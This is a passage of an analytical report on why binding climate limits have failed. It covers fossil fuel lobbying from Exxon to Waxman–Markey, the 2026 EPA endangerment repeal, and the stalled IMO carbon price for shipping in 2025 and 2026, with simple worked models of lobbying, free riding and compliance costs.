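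Exxon's scientists had been uncertain too, but the error range on their projections excluded zero warming. Supran and colleagues put that range at about 21% either way, close to the 16% in independent work.

Companies also worked through the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group that American manufacturers, oil and coal producers, carmakers and utilities set up in 1989. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in a draft primer for members that the basis of the greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied, though nobody could yet predict the size of the warming accurately. They also examined the main arguments of climate sceptics and found them unconvincing. The coalition dropped that part from the final version, as Andrew Revkin reported in the New York Times in 2009, and continued to promote doubt.

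The coalition lost BP in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999, and closed in 2002. Melnick (2025), in *Information and Climate (In)action*, dates the change in Exxon's message to a 2014 shareholder report that acknowledged climate risks. By 2023, Melnick notes, the chief executive, Darren Woods, was endorsing carbon pricing, although the company still planned to produce more oil.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

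Doubt about the science was only one of the arguments against limits, and in the US Senate the cost of limits and the exemption of developing countries mattered more. The Senate's unanimous resolution of July 1997 was based on these two objections, neither of which depended on whether the climate was warming. Senators demanded that developing countries accept specific, scheduled commitments in the same period as rich countries.

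Robert Byrd, the lead sponsor, was a Democrat from West Virginia, a coal state, and his co-sponsor, Chuck Hagel, was a Republican from Nebraska. The miners' union and the main American labour federation opposed the planned treaty alongside the employers. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls this "double representation": polluting industries have influence in right-wing parties through their owners and in left-wing parties through their workers, so changing the party in power does not remove the opposition.

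In September 1997 the Global Climate Coalition and its allies began a $13m advertising campaign against the treaty. Their main arguments were that the treaty would raise energy prices and would not cover most countries. The senators had already voted, so the advertisements cannot explain the outcome of the vote.

The unanimous vote makes the opposition look larger than it was, because the resolution was not binding and senators risked nothing by supporting it. John Kerry and others who wanted a treaty voted for it, reasoning that developing countries could satisfy it with lighter duties than rich ones. But the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so fossil fuel states and their allies could block one with 34 votes, without persuading the majority.

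### Waxman–Markey and the effect of lobbying

The United States came closest to a national limit on emissions with the Waxman–Markey bill. It would have let companies trade permits under a cap and cut national emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Senate Democrats abandoned the effort a year later, a few votes short.

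The economist Kyle Meng recounts in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that companies spent more than $700m on lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010. Spending alone is a poor measure of influence, because both sides spent heavily and a company's public position may not match its interests. Meng and fellow economist Ashwin Rode therefore used market prices to work out who expected to gain or lose.

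#### From share prices to a 13-point estimate

During the debate, traders could bet on whether the bill would become law. The price of the bet gave a running estimate of its chances, and Meng and Rode compared changes in that price with changes in each company's share price:

effect of the bill on a firm = unusual change in its share price / change in the bill's chances

As an invented example, suppose the bill's chances rise from 50% to 55% and a firm's shares fall by 0.2% more than expected given the rest of the market. Dividing −0.2% by 0.05 gives −4%, the loss investors would expect if the bill went from impossible to certain. One day's prices would prove little, so the economists looked for the pattern over the whole debate.

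Researchers compared what each firm expected to gain or lose from the regulation with what it spent on lobbying. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers. General Electric and Pacific Gas and Electric stood to gain and were among the highest spenders. The two sides spent similar amounts, but lobbying by the expected losers had more effect.

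Meng and Rode estimated that effect with a game-theoretic model in which each firm lobbies to move the bill's chances in its own favour. Lobbying by both sides combined lowered those chances by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Earlier research valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467bn, and 13% of that is about $60bn.

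On this estimate, lobbying hurt the bill's chances, but the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. The Democrats had also lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Edward Kennedy's death, and President Obama had given priority to health care. The estimate depends on a small betting market having judged the odds well, and on a model of how lobbying works. Meng and Rode could not tell why the firms that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively, but they suggest that these firms may have organised better, understood the bill better or had more practice lobbying on related issues.

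#### Free permits as a side payment

Meng's earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150bn. Industries entitled to free permits did better than comparable industries that weren't entitled to them, so the permits worked as a side payment and lowered c, the cost of the limit in the signing test. Meng and Rode concluded that giving more permits to the firms that lobbied hardest against the bill could have improved its chances. The bill's sponsors already planned to give away about 85% of the permits at first, and they still lost. Better targeting might have helped, but every permit given to a coal company is unavailable for household rebates or clean energy.

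### The repeal of the endangerment finding

After the bill failed, President Obama turned to the EPA's existing powers. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it finds that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may endanger health or welfare. It had made this endangerment finding for greenhouse gases in 2009, two years after the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the Act covered them.

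When the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it argued mainly that Congress had never given it this authority. Jackson Walker's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* describes this as a deliberate choice to argue about the law and avoid debating climate science. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) objects that Congress never rejected the authority and built on it in later laws.

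The agency did use climate modelling for a second argument. According to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, the agency concluded that the vehicle standards were futile because even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely change the global temperature. This is a legal argument for free riding. Hardly any single sector in a single country could change the temperature much on its own, so the same reasoning would excuse almost every emitter.

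The proposed rule had drawn on a report by a small group of climate sceptics that the Energy Department had convened. A federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws, and the EPA replaced the report with a new analysis. In July the states, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal asked the court to pause the case because the public had never seen the new methods and data. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes their motion and calls the reason trivial. He suspects that the challengers want to delay a ruling until a new president can reverse the policy.

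The repeal took effect on 20 April. *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that industry groups were among those asking the court to review it. On 5 October a panel of judges refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal while the case continues, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026).

#### What the oil industry wanted

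The oil industry supported only part of the attack on the finding. The American Petroleum Institute, its largest trade group, had fought the vehicle standards in court. API (2025) argued that the standards would have effectively banned new petrol cars, which burn its members' main product. But Reuters reported in *US oil lobby group backs repeal of key climate rule for vehicles* (2026) that the group's president, Mike Sommers, said it would not support repealing the finding for power plants and other stationary sites, where it thought the EPA clearly had authority.

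One likely reason is that federal regulation protects companies from lawsuits. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases displaced federal common-law claims against polluters. If the EPA lacks that authority, companies may lose this protection and states may gain more freedom to set their own limits, according to E&E News' *EPA endangerment repeal could expose industry to legal blowback*.

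MNI (2026) notes that the EPA left the finding in place during Trump's first term, when industry groups were among the opponents of repeal. The administration has since gone further than parts of the industry wanted. Vested interests helped make climate regulation contentious, but by 2026 the politicians opposing it had their own goals.

### How much the stake grew

The world produces far more fossil fuel than it did when governments signed the climate convention. The rounded figures below come from the Energy Institute's yearly review of energy statistics, except those for carbon dioxide, which come from the Global Carbon Project.

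| | 1992 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, barrels a day | 66 million | 97 million |
| Natural gas, cubic metres | 2.0 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| Coal, tonnes | 4.5 billion | 9.2 billion |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, tonnes | 22 billion | 38 billion |

Output shows how much people use now, but political resistance also depends on what they expect to use later. Researchers estimate this from committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for a normal lifetime:

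committed emissions = yearly emissions × remaining years of use

If a ten-year-old coal plant emits 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year and runs for its normal 40 years, it will emit another 120 million tonnes, which are called its committed emissions. In 2010 Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated the committed emissions of the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and other equipment at 496 billion tonnes. Dan Tong and colleagues, including Davis and Caldeira, repeated the estimate in 2019 with more detailed data and got 658 billion, about a third more. Planned power plants would have added 188 billion.

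Tong's team compared this with a remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of 420 to 580 billion tonnes. So by 2018, the year of their data, meeting the goal already required owners to close equipment early, run it less or capture its emissions. Piers Forster and colleagues estimated that by the start of 2025, the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C had shrunk to 130 billion tonnes.

Tong's estimate of committed emissions is rough and could range from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long equipment lasts and how heavily its owners use it. Old plants also become cheaper to close, and owners often shut them early when gas or solar power undercuts them. On the supply side, Kelly Trout and colleagues (2022) found that fields and mines already in production or under development held enough fuel to release 936 billion tonnes. Almost 40% of that fuel would have to stay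 in the ground to keep an even chance of meeting the 1.5°C goal.

#### The money at risk

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that private oil and gas companies were worth about $6 trillion. Their value could fall by 25% ($1.5 trillion) if governments met all their climate goals, and by up to 60% ($3.6 trillion) if the world got on track to limit warming to 1.5°C. The estimate excludes state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco, which hold most of the world's reserves.

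Many of the people who would lose money from climate policy do not think of themselves as oil investors. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) traced the ownership of more than 43,000 oil and gas production assets and found that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would wipe out about $1.4 trillion in future profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors, mainly in rich countries and often through pension funds. Countries that import their oil therefore also have voters with money invested in it.

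### Whether the stake was already decisive in 1992

Growth in fossil fuel interests is not enough to support the counter-case. If opponents were already strong enough to block a binding treaty in 1992, governments did not lose a deal by waiting. Much of the early record suggests that they were. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, but industry lobbied hard against it and the member states, which had to agree unanimously, never adopted it. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a broad energy tax. It passed the House, but senators from energy states helped defeat it, and Congress settled for a small increase in fuel tax. In 1995 oil exporters and American lobbyists kept the first COP from adopting a voting rule.

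American opposition also did not follow the size of the industry. The country's crude oil output fell from about 7 million barrels a day in 1992 to 5 million in 2008, then rose to more than 13 million as producers learned to extract oil from shale. The Senate rejected emissions limits while oil production was falling, and again while coal was near its peak. Coal output has more than halved since 2008, but coal's political defenders remained influential long after the decline began.

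China fits the counter-case better. It had roughly 200 gigawatts of coal power in 2000 and almost 1,200 by the end of 2024. Tong's team attributed 41% of the world's committed emissions to China. An early limit that steered this construction towards other energy sources would have required far fewer plant closures than a limit would today. But China also refused binding caps in the 1990s, because it expected to need more energy to escape poverty, so a party can oppose a limit to protect assets it hasn't built yet.

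The size of the economic stake in fossil fuels also depends on what it is compared with. Fossil fuel emissions grew by about 70% between 1992 and 2024, while the world economy more than doubled, so each dollar of output now depends on less fossil fuel. For importing countries, cheap clean energy has lowered the cost of limiting fossil fuel use, even though the stock of assets that a limit would strand has grown.

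The record therefore supports a weaker counter-case than the claim that delay let the opposition grow until it became decisive. The opposition could block binding limits from the beginning, and better information did not remove that power. Delay then added a large stock of new plants, mostly in Asia, that any later limit would have to deal with. Information may also have mattered more at the start. John Sununu, chief of staff to President George H. W. Bush until December 1991, doubted the climate models and argued against commitments. Stronger evidence would have made that position harder to defend but might not have changed it, since cost was the other objection.

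### Free riding or distributional conflict

Economists usually explain weak climate treaties by free riding. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argue that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would watch one another and hold back when others did. They found little sign of this. When the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, for example, European governments ratified it anyway and later created a carbon market. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict within countries over who gains and loses explains more, and that whether a government acts depends on whether domestic supporters of climate policy defeat its opponents.

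Keith Schnakenberg and Amanda Kennard replied in 2023 that the theory of free riding does not make the prediction that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. A simple model shows why. Let a country choose how much to cut emissions, a, so as to maximise

b × (a + cuts by everyone else) − k × a² / 2

where b is the country's own benefit from each unit cut anywhere and k sets how fast its costs rise. The best choice is a = b/k, which does not depend on what other countries do. The country would cut the same amount whether the others kept their promises or broke them. It would still be free riding, because the best cut for the world as a whole is B/k, where B is the benefit to all countries together. A country that receives a tenth of the benefit makes a tenth of the cut.

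So the European response to the American exit is compatible with both theories. Both can be true, because free riding explains why even a government with no fossil fuel industry does too little, and distributional conflict explains why similar countries differ so much. Genovese combines them in *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*. She writes that the costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers, and that this helps turn climate change into a collective action problem in which countries fail to cooperate. In her account, the Paris Agreement tried to build coalitions of domestic winners instead of enforcing targets from above.

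Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale (2021) offer a theory of how the conflict changes over time. They divide owners into those whose assets cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and those whose assets are threatened by it, such as coastal homes and fisheries. Climate policy reduces the value of the first group's assets, and warming reduces the value of the second's. As the policies and the damage grow, more owners stand to lose their whole livelihood and fight harder. This could favour limits on emissions, because the first group loses money and influence as its assets lose value. It could also make politics more bitter without producing agreement. Many of the people most exposed to climate damage are poor and own little.

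### When doubt is worth spreading

The theory of distributional conflict does not explain why fossil fuel companies spent money on spreading doubt. They would have had no reason to if everyone already knew the facts and fought only over the costs. Melnick models this behaviour formally. In the model, an interest group knows how severe climate change is and can misreport it to voters, at a cost. Voters know that the group has a motive to mislead them, but its message still affects their beliefs, and a politician seeking re-election takes that effect into account.

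A stripped-down example with invented numbers shows how this works. Voters support a limit only if they think the chance of severe harm is above 40%. The group always reports "mild" when the harm is mild, and sometimes reports "mild" when it is severe. If q is the voters' initial belief that the harm is severe and m is the share of severe cases that the group misreports, then after hearing "mild" they believe the chance of severe harm is

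q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)

| Initial belief in severe harm (q) | How often the group can misreport severe harm and still prevent support for a limit |
|---|---|
| 20% | Always, but voters would not support a limit anyway |
| 50% | Up to 67% of the time |
| 90% | Up to 7% of the time |

At 20% the group has no need to mislead anyone, and at 90% it can mislead voters only rarely before they stop believing it, so misreporting is most useful in between. Melnick's fuller model gives the same pattern, which fits Exxon's record fairly well. The company did little to spread doubt when few people worried about warming, did a great deal around the time of Kyoto, and moderated its message as the evidence became overwhelming.

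Melnick treats this as a partial alternative to Aklin and Mildenberger's theory. He argues that uncertainty itself can cause distributional conflict, and that if everyone knew how exposed each country was, governments could share the costs and compensate the losers more easily. If he is right, a trusted forecasting tool could help a great deal, because it would shorten the period in which people can benefit from doubt.

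In the model, countries' efforts also reinforce each other, because voters learn about the danger from what other governments do. Melnick notes that the average number of climate laws per adopting country rose from 1.4 in 1990 to 4.4 in 2020, and that environmental policy tightened at the same time in most of the 40 countries in an OECD index. But he assumes this reinforcement rather than deriving it, and falling solar prices or shared EU rules could produce the same correlation. The number of laws is also weak evidence of their effect. The hardest case for the model is the United States, where Exxon now accepts the science and the federal government has repealed its emissions limits.

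### Industries that gain from limits

Economic growth creates supporters of limits on emissions as well as opponents. The International Energy Agency estimated that about 35 million people worked in clean energy in 2022, compared with 32 million in fossil fuels. It expected investment in clean energy to reach $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice the amount for oil, gas and coal. Its definition of clean energy includes power grids, nuclear plants and efficiency measures, so not all of these workers and investors have a reason to want a cap on emissions.

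In 2010, the year the Senate gave up on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, two Texas oil refiners funded a ballot measure to suspend California's climate law. Clean technology investors joined environmental groups to oppose it, and the opponents raised about three times as much money as the supporters. More than 60% of voters rejected the measure. California had supported renewable energy for years, so by then the state had wealthy people who would have lost money if the law had been suspended.

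Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015) that governments can create such supporters on purpose. Subsidies for renewable energy first build up an industry, which then backs stricter measures such as a carbon price. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar and wind power, for example, gave farmers, manufacturers and their workers a stake in the energy transition. Entrenched interests can then favour limits, much as chemical companies with substitutes to sell came to accept limits on ozone-depleting gases.

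The new interests are still weaker in some places than their size suggests. General Electric and the other expected winners from Waxman–Markey spent as much on lobbying as the expected losers but had less influence. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 sent much of its clean energy investment to Republican districts, and in 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of its tax credits. In July 2025 Congress ended the wind and solar credits early, and most of the 18 who were still in office voted for the change. Credits for nuclear power, batteries and some manufacturing survived in part, so the lobbying may have helped.

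A clean energy company also gains from selling more equipment, whether or not its customers burn less coal. Clean energy made up about a tenth of China's economy in 2024, according to an analysis for Carbon Brief. Developers there began building more than 90 gigawatts of new coal power the same year, the most since 2015.

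## The carbon price on shipping, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 a large majority of governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that makes rules for ships, approved a binding carbon price for international shipping. By December 2026 the IMO had twice failed to adopt it. Its members had agreed unanimously in 2023 to bring the sector's emissions to net zero by or around 2050. Ships burn 350 million tonnes of fuel oil a year and produce about 3% of human-caused greenhouse gas emissions, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*.

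Shipping is a useful comparison with the UN climate talks because no single government has a veto at the IMO. The IMO explains that its members usually decide by consensus, but any of them can ask for a vote. The carbon price would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and an amendment needs support from two-thirds of the parties that vote yes or no. It becomes binding 16 months later unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object within the first ten months. Governments that don't respond are counted as accepting, so the carbon price would not have needed the kind of ratification that kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol.

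### How the framework works

The Net-Zero Framework combines a fuel standard with a carbon price. It covers ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which cause over 85% of the sector's emissions. The standard limits a ship's greenhouse gas fuel intensity, which is the emissions per unit of energy it uses, counting those from extracting and producing the fuel. The current average intensity is 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule.

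Each year has a lenient "base target" and a stricter "direct compliance target", and both tighten over time. A ship that misses a target must make up the difference, usually by buying remedial units from a new Net-Zero Fund, one for each excess tonne. The starting price is $100 a tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target. For a ship that misses both targets, the yearly bill in dollars is

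bill = E × [380 × (G − B) + 100 × (B − D)] / 1,000,000

E is the energy the ship uses, in megajoules, G is its fuel intensity, B is the base target, and D is the direct compliance target. Dividing by a million converts grams to tonnes.

A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil a year uses about 400 million megajoules of energy and, at the average emissions intensity, causes 37,300 tonnes of emissions. The approved text set the base target 4% below that average intensity in 2028 and 8% below it in 2030. The direct compliance target was 17% below the average in 2028 and 21% below it in 2030.

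| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Base target (g/MJ) | 89.6 | 85.8 |
| Direct compliance target (g/MJ) | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Tonnes charged at $380 | 1,493 | 2,986 |
| Tonnes charged at $100 | 4,852 | 4,852 |
| Bill for the year | $1.05m | $1.62m |

The owner could also switch fuels. If a quarter of the ship's energy came from a clean fuel with an intensity of 15, the ship's overall intensity would fall to 73.7. In 2028 that would be below the stricter target, and the ship would earn almost 1,500 surplus units, which the owner could save or sell. Another owner could use them in place of the $380 units, so they might sell for up to $565,000 in total.

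The IMO (2025) planned to use the fund to reward low-emission ships, pay for research and infrastructure in developing countries, and soften the effects on small islands and the poorest states. The fund was expected to raise up to $15bn a year from 2030, and part of it would have been a side payment to countries that feared higher transport costs.

### From approval to a second deferral

The April 2025 count comes from Dialogue Earth, and the October count comes from Schuler (2025), *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The May 2026 figures are a count of speeches reported in Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*.

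| Date | Decision or discussion | Count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Vote to approve the draft | 63 for, 16 against, 24 abstentions |
| October 2025 | Vote to adjourn for a year | 57 for, 49 against, 21 abstentions |
| May 2026 | Debate, no vote | 55 backed the framework, 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it |
| September 2026 | Working group, no vote | No official count |
| December 2026 | Adoption deferred again | No vote on adoption |

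The United States had walked out of the April 2025 talks, and the 16 opponents were oil-producing states. Supporters cast 80% of the votes that counted, above the two-thirds needed for adoption. But MARPOL requires at least six months between circulating an amendment and adopting it, so the final decision had to wait until October.

The Trump administration used those months to threaten the supporters. A week before the October vote, it published a list of possible penalties, including port bans, extra port fees, visa restrictions for crews and sanctions on officials. Schuler reports that it also threatened tariffs, and that the pressure fell especially on developing countries and those most vulnerable to climate change. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025) shows that the April vote was a roll call, so the administration knew which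 governments to press. During the meeting, Trump wrote that the United States would not accept or obey a global tax on shipping, according to AWP's *Klimaschutz-Paket für die Schifffahrt vorerst gescheitert*.

Singapore then proposed a year's delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so the opponents could stop the framework without having to vote it down. They might have been able to vote it down too. The 49 governments that opposed delay made up 46% of those voting yes or no, and adoption would have needed some of the 57 that voted for delay. Schuler (2025) reports in *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* that delegates from many developing countries called the American pressure "bullying" and "unprecedented".

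In May 2026 governments kept the framework as the main negotiating text but agreed to consider alternatives. Both sides claimed success. The US State Department said its coalition had opened the way to removing the carbon price, while other delegations stressed that the framework had survived (Schuler 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*).

The mood seemed better in September. Observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system to collect payments and reward early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Delegates firmly rejected a Japanese proposal to let shipowners direct their own contributions. Adoption also requires two-thirds, but it is easier to support a type of system than to vote for a particular text under threat of tariffs.

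By late November governments had five sets of amendments to consider, including the original framework, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026). They did not settle their differences in another five days of talks. The IMO then extended its regular committee meeting into 4 December, the day it had reserved for adopting the framework, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

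Supporters never forced a vote on adoption. They may have doubted they had enough votes, and even if the measure had passed, it could have failed later, because two of its opponents, Liberia and Panama, together register roughly a third of the world's tonnage. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had also asked for a measure "agreed by all", according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026). The IMO could formally overrule a minority, but in practice it came close to requiring consensus, as the COP does.

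### The weaker outline

The December meeting approved a different text as the likely basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes it as an attempted compromise between the framework and the weaker alternatives.

It replaces the two targets with a single reduction curve that later splits into two. It leaves open the date of the split and how strict either curve would be, so nobody can calculate the example ship's bill. Tunagur and Saul report in *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* that one person close to the talks expected weak targets until 2040 and stronger ones afterwards.

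The outline also lets a company that misses its target invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the idea. Since the investment could earn a return, the company might profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would probably go to commercially attractive projects, and that small islands would be the last to benefit. The option lowers the cost to shipowners by shrinking the side payment to poorer states, so the deal could lose some of its supporters.

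Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Schuler (2026) notes in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that the IMO's 2023 strategy already calls for emissions to be at least 20% below their 2008 level by that year. The original framework is still formally an option, but Schuler thinks governments are increasingly unlikely to adopt it unchanged.

Even the outline may fail. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main arguments, and Tuvalu's foreign minister said that island states were willing to take the dispute to other bodies, such as the International Court of Justice. Governments are due to resume talks in April 2027.

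### The dispute over cost

*Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025) reports that American officials said the carbon price could raise shipping costs by more than 10%. That seems plausible for the example ship if its owner changes nothing. The owner would pay $105 per tonne of fuel in 2028 and $162 in 2030. If fuel costs $600 a tonne and makes up half the cost of running the ship, total costs would rise by about 9% in 2028 and 13% in 2030.

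Consumer prices would rise much less, because freight is only part of the price. If freight makes up 5% of the price of an import, a 10% rise in shipping costs adds 0.5% to that price. On a remote island where freight is 20% of the price, the same rise adds 2%. A European supporter of the carbon price and a Pacific food importer could therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether the cost was tolerable.

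Before the April vote, the IMO's secretariat, the World Maritime University and outside consultants studied how the measure would affect food supplies, especially in developing countries that import much of their food. In response, governments agreed to assess these effects again between adoption and entry into force, and to keep them under review so that they could adjust the rules. Egypt had asked for a way to deal with the food problem without delaying the measure. This safeguard committed governments to more research but not to any specific payment. In October some developing countries still feared higher food prices and said they had no assurance that the money raised would support a fair transition.

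The approved framework was already a large concession to countries worried about cost. Island states had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, while Angola and others submitted a long list of harms it might cause. At $100 a tonne, a flat levy would have cost the example ship $3.7m in 2028, three and a half times its bill under the framework. Bargaining may have done more than any model to produce this concession.

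There is little sign that cost estimates changed the main opponents' minds or explain the loss of support after April. Governments already had most of the figures when 63 of them voted yes that month. No major finding about the cost came between then and October, but the threats were new.

### The opponents' case and the reply

The United States objected to more than the cost to consumers. In March 2026 it asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, arguing that it would promote expensive fuels that shipowners could not obtain and make existing fleets less reliable. It wanted rules that allowed every fuel and imposed no mandates, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The United States later proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas (LNG).

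A group including Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Algeria argued that the framework lacked the consensus it needed to work. They wanted timetables that reflected the price and supply of clean fuels, and opposed punitive measures. Their complaint is partly circular, since these governments were among those withholding consensus. But 51 speakers wanted changes in May, so doubts extended well beyond a few oil exporters.

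The IMO denies that the framework is a global carbon tax, because it charges only for emissions above the targets and spends the money within the sector. This is accurate, but it does not address the objection that consumers would bear some of the cost.

Supporters have a better answer on fuel supply. A ship that cannot find clean fuel can buy remedial units and keep sailing, so a shortage raises its bill without stopping trade. Suppliers have little reason to build plants for these fuels until a rule creates customers. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said certainty was urgently needed to give fuel producers the confidence to invest, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. If that is right, blocking the framework helps prolong the shortage its opponents complain about.

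Supporters also said no rival proposal could meet the IMO's climate goals. In Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026), campaigners said wind propulsion can cut emissions now and reduce the need for scarce new fuels. They added that dependence on fossil fuels is an economic and security risk. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz made this easier to argue, but it also made governments more anxious about energy supplies. Dominguez said the situation had changed over the previous 18 months, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*.

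### Technical work during the deadlock

While governments argued about the price, their experts kept working on how to measure the emissions it would apply to. In April 2025 the IMO adopted guidelines for measuring methane and nitrous oxide from ship engines. It also approved a method for reviewing the standard emission figures for each type of fuel, and a scientific group produced a spreadsheet so that governments could submit their data in the same format.

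A year later Dominguez praised progress on calculating fuel intensity, certifying fuels and counting emissions over a fuel's whole life. On economics, he could only welcome efforts towards a "shared understanding" of a fair transition, as MarineLink's *MEPC 84 Begins* records. The May meeting updated the guidelines on monitoring emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*, and scheduled a workshop on tracing fuels from source to ship.

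These measurements can determine who makes money. Liquefied natural gas looks much cleaner if the calculation leaves out methane leaks from wells and pipelines, so Brazil and environmental groups asked the IMO to account for those leaks. The United States submitted emission figures for its corn ethanol and soybean fuels, and Brazil argued for ethanol. Better measurement can narrow such disputes, but governments have a reason to argue for the method that favours their exports.

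The political deadlock eventually slowed the technical work too. In September 2026 negotiators spent so long on the main text that they postponed all draft guidelines for applying the measures and the work on life-cycle emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO ends London decarbonisation talks with Net-Zero concerns unresolved*. The experts had made the rule easier to apply, but this had not made governments more willing to adopt it.

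### Ships ordered during the delay

A ship can sail for 25 years or more, so each order placed before a rule exists may add to the rule's future opponents. If the example ship runs for 25 years without changing fuel, it will cause about 930,000 tonnes of emissions. If shipyards replace one twenty-fifth of the fleet each year, and all the new ships burn oil, the ships ordered each year will cause about as much pollution over their lifetimes as the whole fleet causes in a year. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that owners are ordering more ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades.

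Ships powered by LNG show how an investment can change its owner's interests. Suppose such a ship has a fuel intensity of 80 and uses as much energy as the earlier example. In 2028 it would meet the base target and pay only about $100,000 for missing the stricter one. But under the approved timetable the base target falls below 80 in 2032, and the ship would then incur the higher charge as well. An owner who orders the ship in 2026 might receive it in 2029, only three years before the higher charge applies. Dnews reports that some shipowners with large investments in LNG vessels have sided with the framework's opponents.

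The lock-in is weaker than for a coal plant, because many ships can burn some biofuel and owners can convert engines or add sails. New orders have also created support for a global framework. Container lines and other regular carriers have invested $150bn in dual-fuel ships, which can switch between conventional and cleaner fuels. Their trade association says the emission savings depend on an effective global framework. Without one, a carrier that pays more for clean fuel may lose business to competitors that don't.

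### Coercion or entrenched interests

American pressure explains the October result better than oil producers' interests do. Shipping uses about 7% of the world's oil, so producers had a clear interest in stopping the framework. But they had the same interest in April 2025, when they lost by 63 votes to 16, and it cannot have grown enough in six months to change the result. The American pressure followed a change of government. Before that change, the United States had joined the unanimous net-zero decision in 2023.

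The signing test from the first section shows how a threat works. Suppose a small country would gain 1 from the limit after paying its costs, but believes there is a 30% chance that a yes vote will bring tariffs costing it 10. The expected penalty is 3, so the country now expects to lose 2 from voting yes. Better climate science would not remove that penalty. Even a country with far more to gain may give in, because its vote probably won't decide the outcome, while the tariffs would fall on it alone.

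Coercion and vested interests partly overlap as explanations. The United States is the world's largest oil producer, and its rival proposal would reward the use of gas that it exports. Its large market gave it a means of pressure that the other oil producers lacked. But unlike Exxon in the 1990s, the shipping companies that would have paid the charge asked for a global rule through their main associations, partly because they feared differing regional rules, such as the EU's existing charge on shipping emissions.

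European governments might have used that fear to bargain. Martin Kröger, head of the German shipowners' association, said the EU could have changed the outcome of the October meeting by offering to adapt its regional rules to a global system. He thought it had instead stayed silent and completely underestimated how many governments were ready to switch sides.

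## Ozone, sulphur and seabed mining: treaties that knowledge or models helped

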